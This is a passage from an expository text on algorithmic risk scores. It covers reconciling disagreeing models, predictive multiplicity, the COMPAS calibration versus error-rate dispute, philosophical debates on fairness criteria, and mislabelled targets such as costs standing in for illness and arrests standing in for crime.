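The published version rounds the correction to a grid, which reduces the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16 but limits the number of models the procedure can end with. Because of that limit, Roth and colleagues can prove that improvements measured on a sample carry over to the population it came from, provided the sample includes no data used to train either model.

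Suppose both models have a squared error of at most 0.1, and we want 95 percent confidence that they will agree to within 0.05 for 95 percent of people. Leaving out constant factors, the number of rounds needed is 0.1/0.05³, or 800. If the same cases can be reused safely from round to round, the number of past cases needed is just under 34,000. The constants in the proof by Roth and colleagues raise the maximum number of rounds to 25,600, which is still little work for a computer. Neither the number of rounds nor the number of cases grows with the number of features in the record, whereas the data needed to average over a person's nearest neighbours grows rapidly with every added feature.

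### What the reconciled models still get wrong

Stern also gives an example of six patients, three of whom have the event that doctors want to predict. There are nine ways for a model to sort them into a high-risk group and a low-risk group of three patients each so that the high-risk group contains two of the events. All nine are equally good by the usual measures, and with only six patients there is no basis for choosing among them.

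The situation changes with more patients. The next table has 100 times as many patients as the example and uses two of the nine ways as models A and B. The event is death, and the models disagree on a patient if their scores differ by more than 0.1.

| Patients | Number | Died | Score from A | Score from B | Both after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk in both models | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
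| High risk only in A | 200 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| High risk only in B | 200 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Low risk in both models | 100 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Models A and B both start out calibrated, since 200 of the 300 patients each model scores at 0.67 died. But half of the 200 patients whom only A rates as high risk died, so for that group A's score of 0.67 is too high and B's score of 0.33 is too low. After four corrections, both models give a score of 0.50 to all 400 patients on whom they differed, and each model's squared error falls from 0.222 to 0.204.

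The models now agree about everyone but are still badly wrong about 200 people. Every patient with a score of 0.67 died, and every patient with a score of 0.33 survived. Reconcile doesn't change these scores because it only adjusts scores on which the models disagree. Roth and colleagues mention a stricter requirement, cross-calibration, under which scores must match outcomes for every combination of the two models' scores. That would correct the 0.67 to 1 and the 0.33 to 0, reducing the error to 0.167. It would not correct errors that neither model's scores reveal, such as those caused by a risk factor missing from both records.

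Roth and colleagues write that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. If people do have true probabilities, each correction brings a model's scores closer to them on average, because the squared distance from the true probabilities falls by exactly as much as the squared error. An individual's score can still move further from the true probability, as it did for the employed man who drinks heavily.

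Roth and colleagues also consider a man called Kasey, one of the few people on whom two reconciled models still differ. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They argue that an agency can treat such people with special care because there are few of them. It could refer Kasey's case to a panel of experts, or use whichever score is better for him.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because all the remaining disagreements could fall within one of them. Roth and colleagues prove that, after reconciliation, the two models' average scores for a group that makes up a share μ of the population differ by at most α/μ + ε. If α and ε are both 0.05, the averages can differ by at most 0.15 for a group that makes up half the population. For a group that makes up 5 percent, the formula gives 1.05, which is no limit because scores range only from 0 to 1.

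The method also offers a limited way to contest a score. Roth and colleagues describe a "contestable" model that comes with its own set of test data. Anyone can challenge it by naming a group, and the model is corrected if the group is large enough and the group's average score is far enough from its actual rate. A prisoner who disputes his score of 0.7 could use this to show that 0.7 is too high for a large group of men to which he belongs, but not that it is too high for him.

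### Reconcile on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five data sets, covering income, credit, crime rates, reoffending and responses to the American Community Survey. They built pairs of models whose squared errors were within 0.05 of each other but whose scores were more than 0.2 apart for at least 5 percent of people. Some pairs combined two types of model, and others used the same type trained on different people or different features.

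In 4,517 runs, the procedure always finished in one to seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Squared errors fell, and in nearly every run no gaps above 0.2 remained between scores for the same person. This standard is lenient, since it counts scores of 0.35 and 0.50 as agreement. Still, the results show that most of the large disagreements in these data sets came from errors that a modest amount of new data could correct.

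Behzad and colleagues also reconciled whole collections of models one after another, and the order affected the result. On the income data, one order ended with a squared error of 0.155 and another with 0.146. So two agencies with the same models and data could reconcile them in different orders and give some people different scores. They could reconcile their two results, but that would restart the process, and someone could always bring in another model.

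A consensus reached this way is still better supported than a majority vote. Behzad and colleagues gradually replaced the models in a collection with ones that gave random predictions. Majority voting became much less accurate after two or three replacements, while sequential reconciliation stayed accurate until no good models were left. Each correction depends on observed outcomes, so bad models cannot determine the result just by outnumbering good ones.

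### How often models disagree about a person

Most agencies train several models, choose one, and discard the rest without reconciling them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposes two measures of how many people's classifications depend on that choice. Ambiguity is the share of people whose classification would change under at least one model about as accurate as the best. Discrepancy is the largest share whose classification would change if the agency switched to one of those models.

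Marx and colleagues calculated ambiguity and discrepancy for data on COMPAS defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. They used linear models, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. When they allowed competing models to be 1 percent less accurate than the best, the ambiguity was 44 percent and the discrepancy was over 17 percent. Almost half of the defendants could have received the opposite label from a model that an agency would have had little reason to reject. Marx and colleagues think these people should have a say in the choice of model and be able to contest their predictions.

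They also give an extreme example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people in each of the four combinations. People with exactly one of the two features have the outcome, and nobody else does. The best linear models are right about 75 people. There are four such models, each wrong about a different 25 people, so any two of them disagree about 50 people, and each of the 100 people gets conflicting predictions from the four.

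The data in this example are not ambiguous, because a rule that flags people with exactly one feature is right every time. The tie exists only among linear models. Roth and colleagues argue that, in general, equally good models can disagree widely because developers usually look for the best model within one family. Reconcile, by contrast, can produce a model that belongs to neither of the original families.

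Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, studied a more arbitrary source of disagreement, the random starting weights of a neural network's last layer. They trained networks to classify five kinds of medical image, with 50 networks for each combination of image type and network design that differed only in those starting weights. Statistical tests detected no difference in accuracy within these groups, except for two of the 1,000 networks.

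The share of patients whose diagnosis could change with the random numbers the computer started from was 1.2 percent for one network design on blood cell images and 50 percent for another on breast ultrasound. On breast ultrasound, larger networks improved accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 percent and raised the share of patients on whom all 50 networks agreed by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, larger networks were no more accurate, and the amount of disagreement hardly changed.

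In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement about reoffending than the COMPAS figures suggest. They used records from RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, to build 78 scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. They applied the rules to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two rules picked at random gave the same person the same label 91 percent of the time, and all 78 gave matching labels for nearly 70 percent of people.

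The rules in the study could have agreed far less often. Singh and Castillo prove a minimum for how often the models in a set must agree, given their average error rate. Agreement falls to this minimum when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over different people. For 78 rules that each misclassify 35 percent of people, the minimum is 54 percent. The rules agreed much more often than that because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they gave the features very different weights. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold between the two labels.

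The two studies of reoffending measured different things, so their results do not conflict. Marx and colleagues searched all linear models for any that would change a defendant's label. Singh and Castillo counted conflicts only among the 78 rules their search had kept, so the share of people whose label could change is probably higher than the roughly 30 percent they found. They also required that a worse record never lower a person's score, and they suggest that this and the similar error rates may have left less room for disagreement.

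For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 rules produces. Compared with the rules their search started from, this cut the false positive rate on the 2019 releases from 43 to 28 percent and raised the false negative rate from 17 to 31 percent. Overall accuracy rose from about 65 to 71 percent, mainly because most prisoners do not reoffend. They justify the policy by the legal principle that doubts should be resolved in favour of the accused. The principle is a reason to treat a prisoner as low risk when the models conflict, but it is not evidence that the lowest score is true.

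### Mistakes that every model makes

Models can agree about everyone and still mislabel many people. If two of the Catalan rules are each wrong about 35 percent of people and disagree about 9 percent, then both are wrong about roughly 30 percent. Some of these shared mistakes may be unavoidable. If every model gives each man in a group a score of 0.6, they all label him a likely reoffender, and 40 percent of the men will not reoffend. On the outcome view, all the models were wrong about that 40 percent, but on the chance view, the scores behind the labels may have been exactly right.

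Lockfisch and colleagues mention a condition under which two models picked at random disagree exactly as often as a single model is wrong. Among patients for whom 80 percent of the models predict a disease, 80 percent must have it, and likewise for every other percentage. In the 80 percent group, the disagreement rate and the error rate are then both 32 percent. If the condition held, a hospital could estimate a model's error rate without waiting for outcomes. But the condition plainly fails for the Catalan rules, which disagree about 9 percent of people and are wrong about far more.

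For medical images, Lockfisch and colleagues recommend that hospitals consult many models and pass a case to a human expert when too few of them agree. This would catch patients whose diagnosis depends on a network's random starting weights, but it would miss another group, found across image types and network designs, whom nearly all 50 networks misdiagnosed in the same way. Because the networks agreed, these patients would seem safe to diagnose automatically. For abdominal CT and retinal scans, larger and more accurate networks made fewer of these shared mistakes, partly because some of them gave a different answer, which would prompt a doctor to look again.

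## What calibration and equal error rates each show about a score

Every model makes mistakes, and an evaluator can find them by comparing outputs with outcomes in two ways. To measure calibration or positive predictive value, the evaluator counts how many of the people who received the same output had the outcome, while error rates require counting how many of the people who had the same outcome received each output. In 2016 a news organisation and a software company applied these two methods to the same tool, COMPAS, and drew opposite conclusions.

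### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Its reporters obtained the scores given to people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests in the two years that followed. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Both sides of the dispute counted a new arrest as reoffending, although police do not arrest everyone who reoffends.

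| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Score above 4, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score above 4, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score of 4 or less, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score of 4 or less, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Of the black defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent had scores above 4, about twice the share among white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups, with a positive predictive value of 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Anthony Flores and his colleagues found that, at each score, black and white defendants had about the same rate of new arrests. ProPublica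 answered that this might satisfy judges, but that it looked very different to defendants whom the tool had wrongly classified as future criminals.

A COMPAS score ranks a defendant's risk against that of other people COMPAS has scored, so a score of 8 doesn't mean a probability of 0.8. Flores's team therefore couldn't test for strict calibration, which would require that 80 percent of people with a predicted probability of 0.8 reoffend. They tested a weaker condition, that people with the same score have the same rate of new arrests in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) also defines calibration this way.

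ProPublica's own table doesn't support its claim that COMPAS often predicted a higher risk for black defendants than they actually had. Among defendants with scores above 4, black defendants were arrested again slightly more often than white defendants. Among those with scores of 4 or less, 35 percent of black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. If we read "higher risk" and "low risk" as claims about how often people in each category are arrested again, both labels understated the rate for black defendants compared with white defendants.

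The figures contain an error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had included too many people who reoffended, and that applying a proper cut-off to the screening dates lowers the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The correction also changes the positive predictive value but hardly affects the error rates, because each error rate covers only people with the same outcome. If we removed a random third of the defendants who had a new arrest, the tool would still have missed about the same share of those who remained, but the positive predictive value would fall from 61 to 51 percent. The correction therefore changes the error rates that ProPublica stressed less than the predictive values that Northpointe relied on, although predictive values can fall in both groups without becoming unequal.

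### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates were not peculiar to COMPAS. Take N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the outcome, and the tool flags pN(1 − FNR) of these, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

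FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. The next table shows this for two groups with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, each with a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

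| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Had the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, had the outcome | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, did not | 75 | 30 |
| Did not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

In both groups, 80 percent of flags are correct, but a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Raising group B's false positive rate to group A's 15 percent without missing more people who have the outcome would mean flagging 120 people without it as well as the 120 with it, so only half of group B's flags would be correct. If the tool instead lowered group A's rate to group B's 3.75 percent and kept 80 percent of its flags correct, it could flag only 75 of the 500 people with the outcome, missing 85 percent of them.

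In the COMPAS data, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and the formula splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates, 51 against 39 percent, multiplies the ratio by 1.63. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who had new arrests, which multiplies it by 1.38. The slightly higher predictive value for black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance there too.

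Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: the scores are calibrated in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

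They proved that a method can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, but a judge learns little from such a score.

A short calculation shows why there are no other exceptions. If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals the group's base rate, p. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of the rest. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, this can happen only when y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, if people with the outcome average 0.7 in both groups, people without it must average 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in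 the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can approximately meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies equally to risks that a parole officer estimates by hand.

### Whether unequal error rates make scores wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues did not say which condition an agency should give up. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not a sign of unfairness. In his example, the organisers of a caving trip have to exclude people over six feet tall. They don't know anyone's height, so they exclude everyone whose stride is longer than a certain length. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall, so stride is a calibrated predictor. More men than women are too tall, and the rule wrongly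 excludes 40 of the 80 men who could have gone safely, a false positive rate of 50 percent, compared with 20 of the 100 women, a rate of 20 percent.

The rule does not overestimate men's heights. If 80 percent of the men and 80 percent of the women it excludes are too tall, it excludes 200 men and 100 women and is wrong about one in five of each. It would overestimate men's heights only if men with a given stride were less often too tall than women with the same stride.

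Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) gives an example in which it is harder to blame the scores. People receive coins at random, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

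| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Landed heads | 9 and 1 | 6 and 4 |
| Average score, landed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, landed tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal, but the algorithm passes only one of the eleven statistical tests of fairness that Hedden collected from the literature, calibration within groups. It fails the other ten, including equal error rates, equal positive predictive values and both balance conditions. Its results differ between the rooms because most of room A's coins are easy to predict, while room B's are close to even. Hedden takes the algorithm to be fair to the people in both rooms and so concludes that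 none of the ten failed conditions is necessary for fairness.

On the chance view, all 40 scores in the example are true, because each one equals the coin's chance. Unequal error rates therefore cannot show that any score is false. Neither can unequal positive predictive values, which Northpointe had treated as the important measure. Chouldechova notes that calibrated scores can also have unequal positive predictive values, because a group's value depends on how far above the threshold its scores lie.

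Calibration doesn't show that a score is true either. A score of 0.5 for everyone would be calibrated in both rooms and would meet all three of Kleinberg's conditions, even though no coin has a chance of 0.5.

Hedden argues that scores should be calibrated because a score should have "the same evidential value" whichever group a person belongs to. If it were not calibrated within the rooms, someone who learned which room a person was in would have a reason to adjust the score. Long similarly argues that if scores are miscalibrated, a court that applies one threshold to everybody in effect applies different standards of risk to different groups.

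People do not come with labels, and Hedden accepts that race, unlike a random room, affects people's circumstances and has been a basis of oppression. These differences do not undermine his argument, which needs only one case in which a fair algorithm fails a test. But they matter when we interpret unequal error rates in a real tool. A room cannot affect how a coin lands, but we cannot be as sure that race had no improper influence on a questionnaire or an arrest record. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of such a problem.

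### Belief and action

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman agrees that predictive value is the measure that matters for belief, but she thinks fairness usually concerns what people do. In Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after the mother finds a live bat in their house. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but untreated rabies would kill the baby. Similarly, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should vote to acquit John of the crime but find him liable if Bill sues, because the consequences of a mistake differ even though the evidence is the same.

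Hellman applies this distinction to a disease test for two groups of 100 people, the Greens and the Blues. Of the people who test positive, 60 of the 80 Greens and 16 of the 21 Blues are sick. A doctor who sees a positive result should therefore be about 75 percent confident that the patient is sick, whichever group the patient is in. But the test detects 60 of the 66 sick Greens and only 16 of the 38 sick Blues, so the doctor can interpret a Blue patient's positive result correctly and still have good reason not to rely on the test to find sick Blues.

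Hellman prefers to compare groups by the ratio of false positives to false negatives. With the COMPAS error rates, this ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants, for whom the tool erred towards false alarms, and 0.5 for white defendants, for whom it erred towards misses. She regards a gap like this as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. It may mean that the data are biased or that the tool adds to an earlier injustice.

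Even as a warning sign, the ratio can be misleading. In Hedden's example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B entirely because of the coins. The algorithm uses a threshold of 0.5 in both rooms, so it treats the two kinds of error as equally serious. An auditor who finds different ratios therefore needs to check how the scores are distributed in each group before concluding that a tool treats errors against one group as less serious.

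Equal error rates do not guarantee each person an equal chance of an accurate prediction, either, as Castro and Loi point out in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*. If the false positive rate is 30 percent in each of two groups, some members of each group may face a 5 percent risk of a false positive and others an 80 percent risk. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, doubts that such measures can settle even whether an algorithm is fair. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that we can judge its harms only by examining the institutions that use it.

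### What an 8 means for Emily

The philosopher Lily Hu criticizes the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing in every group, which she calls the Same Meaning picture. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), she argues that it depends on an undefended answer to the reference class problem. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in each of eight groups. Someone who reads the 8 as a risk would expect 80 percent of these people to have the outcome.

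| Race | Age | Sex | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, because 80 percent of the black people and 80 percent of the white people have the outcome. They are also calibrated by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex, because 92.5 percent of the men and 67.5 percent of the women have it.

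Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her risk is 80 percent if we classify her by score and race, 67.5 percent by score and sex, and 70 percent by score, race, sex and age. Calibration by race supports the first figure only if race is the right reference class for her. Hu argues that people who rely on the Same Meaning picture assume that it is, without giving a reason. They also have to assume this for everybody, so that learning a white defendant's age or sex should never change a judge's estimate.

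Broward County had a similar problem. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of the women. A judge who knew the scores were calibrated by race could still have overestimated the risk that a woman with a high score would reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

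Multicalibration would require the scores to be calibrated by sex as well, and by many combinations of features. Hu accepts that this may improve predictions, but she thinks it solves her problem only to the extent that it solves the reference class problem. She also claims that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group. If a predictor makes mistakes, we can form a group of people who scored 8 and did not have the outcome, so the outcome rate in that group is zero.

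This claim depends on allowing groups that we can identify only after the outcomes are known. In Hedden's example, the predictor makes 12 mistakes about 40 people, but its scores are calibrated, in expectation, in every group we could choose before the coins land. If we count only those groups, an imperfect predictor could in principle be calibrated in all of them. Salmon made a similar restriction when he refused to let "is going to reoffend" divide a reference class. But Hu's main objection doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because her table uses only race, age and sex, which a court usually knows in advance.

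She adds that finding the right classes would not save the picture. It appeals to people who do not know how to interpret a score and want a guarantee that it is equally reliable for everyone. Someone with a general method for finding Emily's reference class could look up the rate in that class and would not need the guarantee. This argument is persuasive about a judge who has all the data, but less so about one who sees only a score and has to trust an auditor. A report that the scores are calibrated by race and by sex rules out two ways they could mislead the second judge, even if many others remain.

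### The reply that calibration concerns only groups

Defenders of calibration can agree that it shows nothing about Emily in particular. They can say it means only that a white person and a black person picked at random from everyone with a score of 8 have the same expected probability of the outcome.

Hu doubts that calibration has much to do with fairness. The algorithm scores individuals, so women don't share a separate "woman score". She thinks it is "cold comfort" to Emily that white and black people with her score have the outcome equally often on average. An average can also hide differences that cancel out. In Hu's table, a score of 8 is too low for white men and too high for white women, and the errors balance exactly.

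Hedden's position is less modest. He asks whether an algorithm is unfair to individuals because of their membership in a group, as distinct from being unfair to the group as a whole or to a person for some other reason. Hu replies that statistics cannot show this either. If an official acts on Emily's score of 8 alone, it is hard to say whether the official is treating her as a white person, as a woman or as a white woman of 20. Even if her score is too high, that does not mean it is too high because she is a woman.

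Hu's criticisms are about fairness, and the reply holds up better as an account of truth. On the frequency view, "80 percent of white people with an 8 have the outcome" and "67.5 percent of women with an 8 have the outcome" are both true, and counting outcomes could have shown either to be false. Emily's 8 looks ambiguous only because the algorithm's output did not specify which of these claims the score represents. Hu grants that her argument need not trouble people who use calibration only as a diagnostic test.

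The test does find real errors. Only 67.5 percent of the women with an 8 have the outcome, so 80 percent is too high for them on average. If each woman has a true chance, at least one woman's chance must be lower than 80 percent, but the test doesn't show whose. Lowering the figure to 67.5 percent for every woman with an 8 would bring it closer to the rate for white women of 20, such as Emily, but would make it 12.5 points too low for black women of 35, for whom 80 percent was exactly right.

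### What a defendant could argue from each measure

Suppose a woman in Broward County received a high COMPAS score and told the judge that 47.5 percent of high-scoring women reoffended, compared with 61.2 percent of high-scoring men. If the judge had taken the score to mean a 60 percent risk, the woman would have a good argument that this was too high for high-scoring women in general, and that 47.5 percent was a better estimate for anyone about whom the court knew only her sex and score. She would not have shown that her own risk was below 60 percent, because she might have had a long record that put her among the women who reoffend most often. Similarly, equal rates for men and women would not have refuted a woman's claim that the score ignored something important about her.

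A black man who received a high score and had no new arrest could point to the 45 percent false positive rate in his group. On the outcome view, his own record already shows that the prediction that he would reoffend was false, and it would have been just as false if the group's rate had been 5 percent. On the chance view, the 45 percent rate does not show that his score was too high, since even true scores can produce unequal error rates. The judge could not have used the rate at the hearing to estimate his risk, because it covers only people who turn out not to reoffend, and nobody knew yet whether he was one of them.

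He could still cite the gap between 45 and 23 percent to ask for an investigation. Northpointe's defenders can answer that much of the gap follows from the base rates of 51 and 39 percent. That answer depends on the base rates being accurate, and they come from arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) point out in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that there are reliable figures for who gets arrested but none for who commits crimes.

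## When the recorded outcome is not the thing predicted

The documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". A judge who takes a high score to mean that the defendant will commit another crime is mistaking a prediction of the label, an arrest, for a prediction of the target, the crime the judge wants to know about.

Suppose that police arrest 30 of 100 people with a score of 0.3 within two years, but 50 commit a crime in that time. "Police will arrest 30 percent of people with this score" is then true, and "30 percent of people with this score will reoffend" is false. On the outcome view, if a man commits a burglary that nobody solves, "he will reoffend" is true and "police will arrest him again" is false. Someone who treats the score as betting odds also has to know whether the bet is on arrest or on reoffending.

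### Constructs and measurements

Social scientists call something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, a construct. They call the procedure they use to measure it an operationalisation. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this distinction to software. Developers operationalise the risk of reoffending through arrests, a patient's need for care through medical bills, and a teacher's effectiveness through pupils' test scores.

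Jacobs and Wallach use height to show how a measurement can go wrong. If you measure someone many times with a ruler, the errors fall on both sides of the true height and the average approaches it. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would not remove this error, and the averages would exaggerate the difference between men and women. A label that is wrong more often for one group than for another causes the same problem, however many cases a developer collects.

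A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, which suggests that the model was unreliable. A reliable measure can still be invalid, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. Britain's Universal Credit system worked out claimants' monthly income by adding up the wages they received in a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, twice their actual income, even though the system had added the wages correctly.

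Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question about the measure |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does it capture the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures known to be valid? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct by mistake? |
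| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that the model did not use? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

Jacobs and Wallach expect COMPAS scores to look plausible, but they think the tool lacks content validity because arrest data include false arrests and omit crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with another tool trained on arrests would not reveal the problem, since the two would probably agree. Consequential validity seems to concern a different question from the other six types of validity. Harmful effects are a good reason not to use a measure, but a measure can do harm and still be correct. Jacobs and Wallach include consequential validity because they think using a measure changes how people understand the construct it is meant to measure.

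### Medical costs in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of a misleading label. It examines a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments. Health systems apply programs of this type to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

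The program used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict how much their care would cost the next year, without using their race. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for extra help. The hospital asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th percentile. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and their health.

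The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, black patients cost an average of $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney disease and anaemia at any given score.

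These results fit together because black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly therefore had to underestimate how ill black patients were compared with white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach even for insured patients, and that discrimination or distrust of doctors may have further reduced how much care black patients used.

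The study's most quoted figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients in the group that qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This shows how large the gap was, but not the effect of changing the label. To measure that effect, they trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

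| Label used for training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted reasonably well by the usual standards, and a developer could have defended any of them, but the choice of label nearly doubled the share of black patients. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent.

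The number of recorded chronic conditions is also a stand-in for illness. A patient who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses, so if black patients had less access to care, the count probably understated their illness too. Blood pressure and laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but someone still had to order the tests. Health systems also wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. A better measure of illness would not test that assumption, and some very ill patients may gain little from a nurse's phone calls.

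Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*, call a health algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. This in effect requires calibration for the target instead of the label. By that standard, the program's scores were false as statements about need, though roughly true as statements about cost.

### Arrests in place of crimes

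According to *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* (Neil and Zanger-Tishler, 2024), most research on bias in criminal risk tools treats arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. But in the 2019 National Crime Victimization Survey, which interviews a sample of American households, victims had reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police. And police make an arrest in only some of the cases they know about.

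Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) studied this last step in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*. They used police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim whom police had recorded as black or white. The records give the offender's race whether or not police arrested anyone, so the researchers could compare arrest rates by race.

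| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

By these figures, police were less likely to arrest black offenders than white ones, the opposite of what many critics of risk tools would expect. Much of the gap reflects where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89 percent of the people recorded as committing simple assault were black, and 26 percent of cases led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57 percent were black, and 54 percent of cases led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates.

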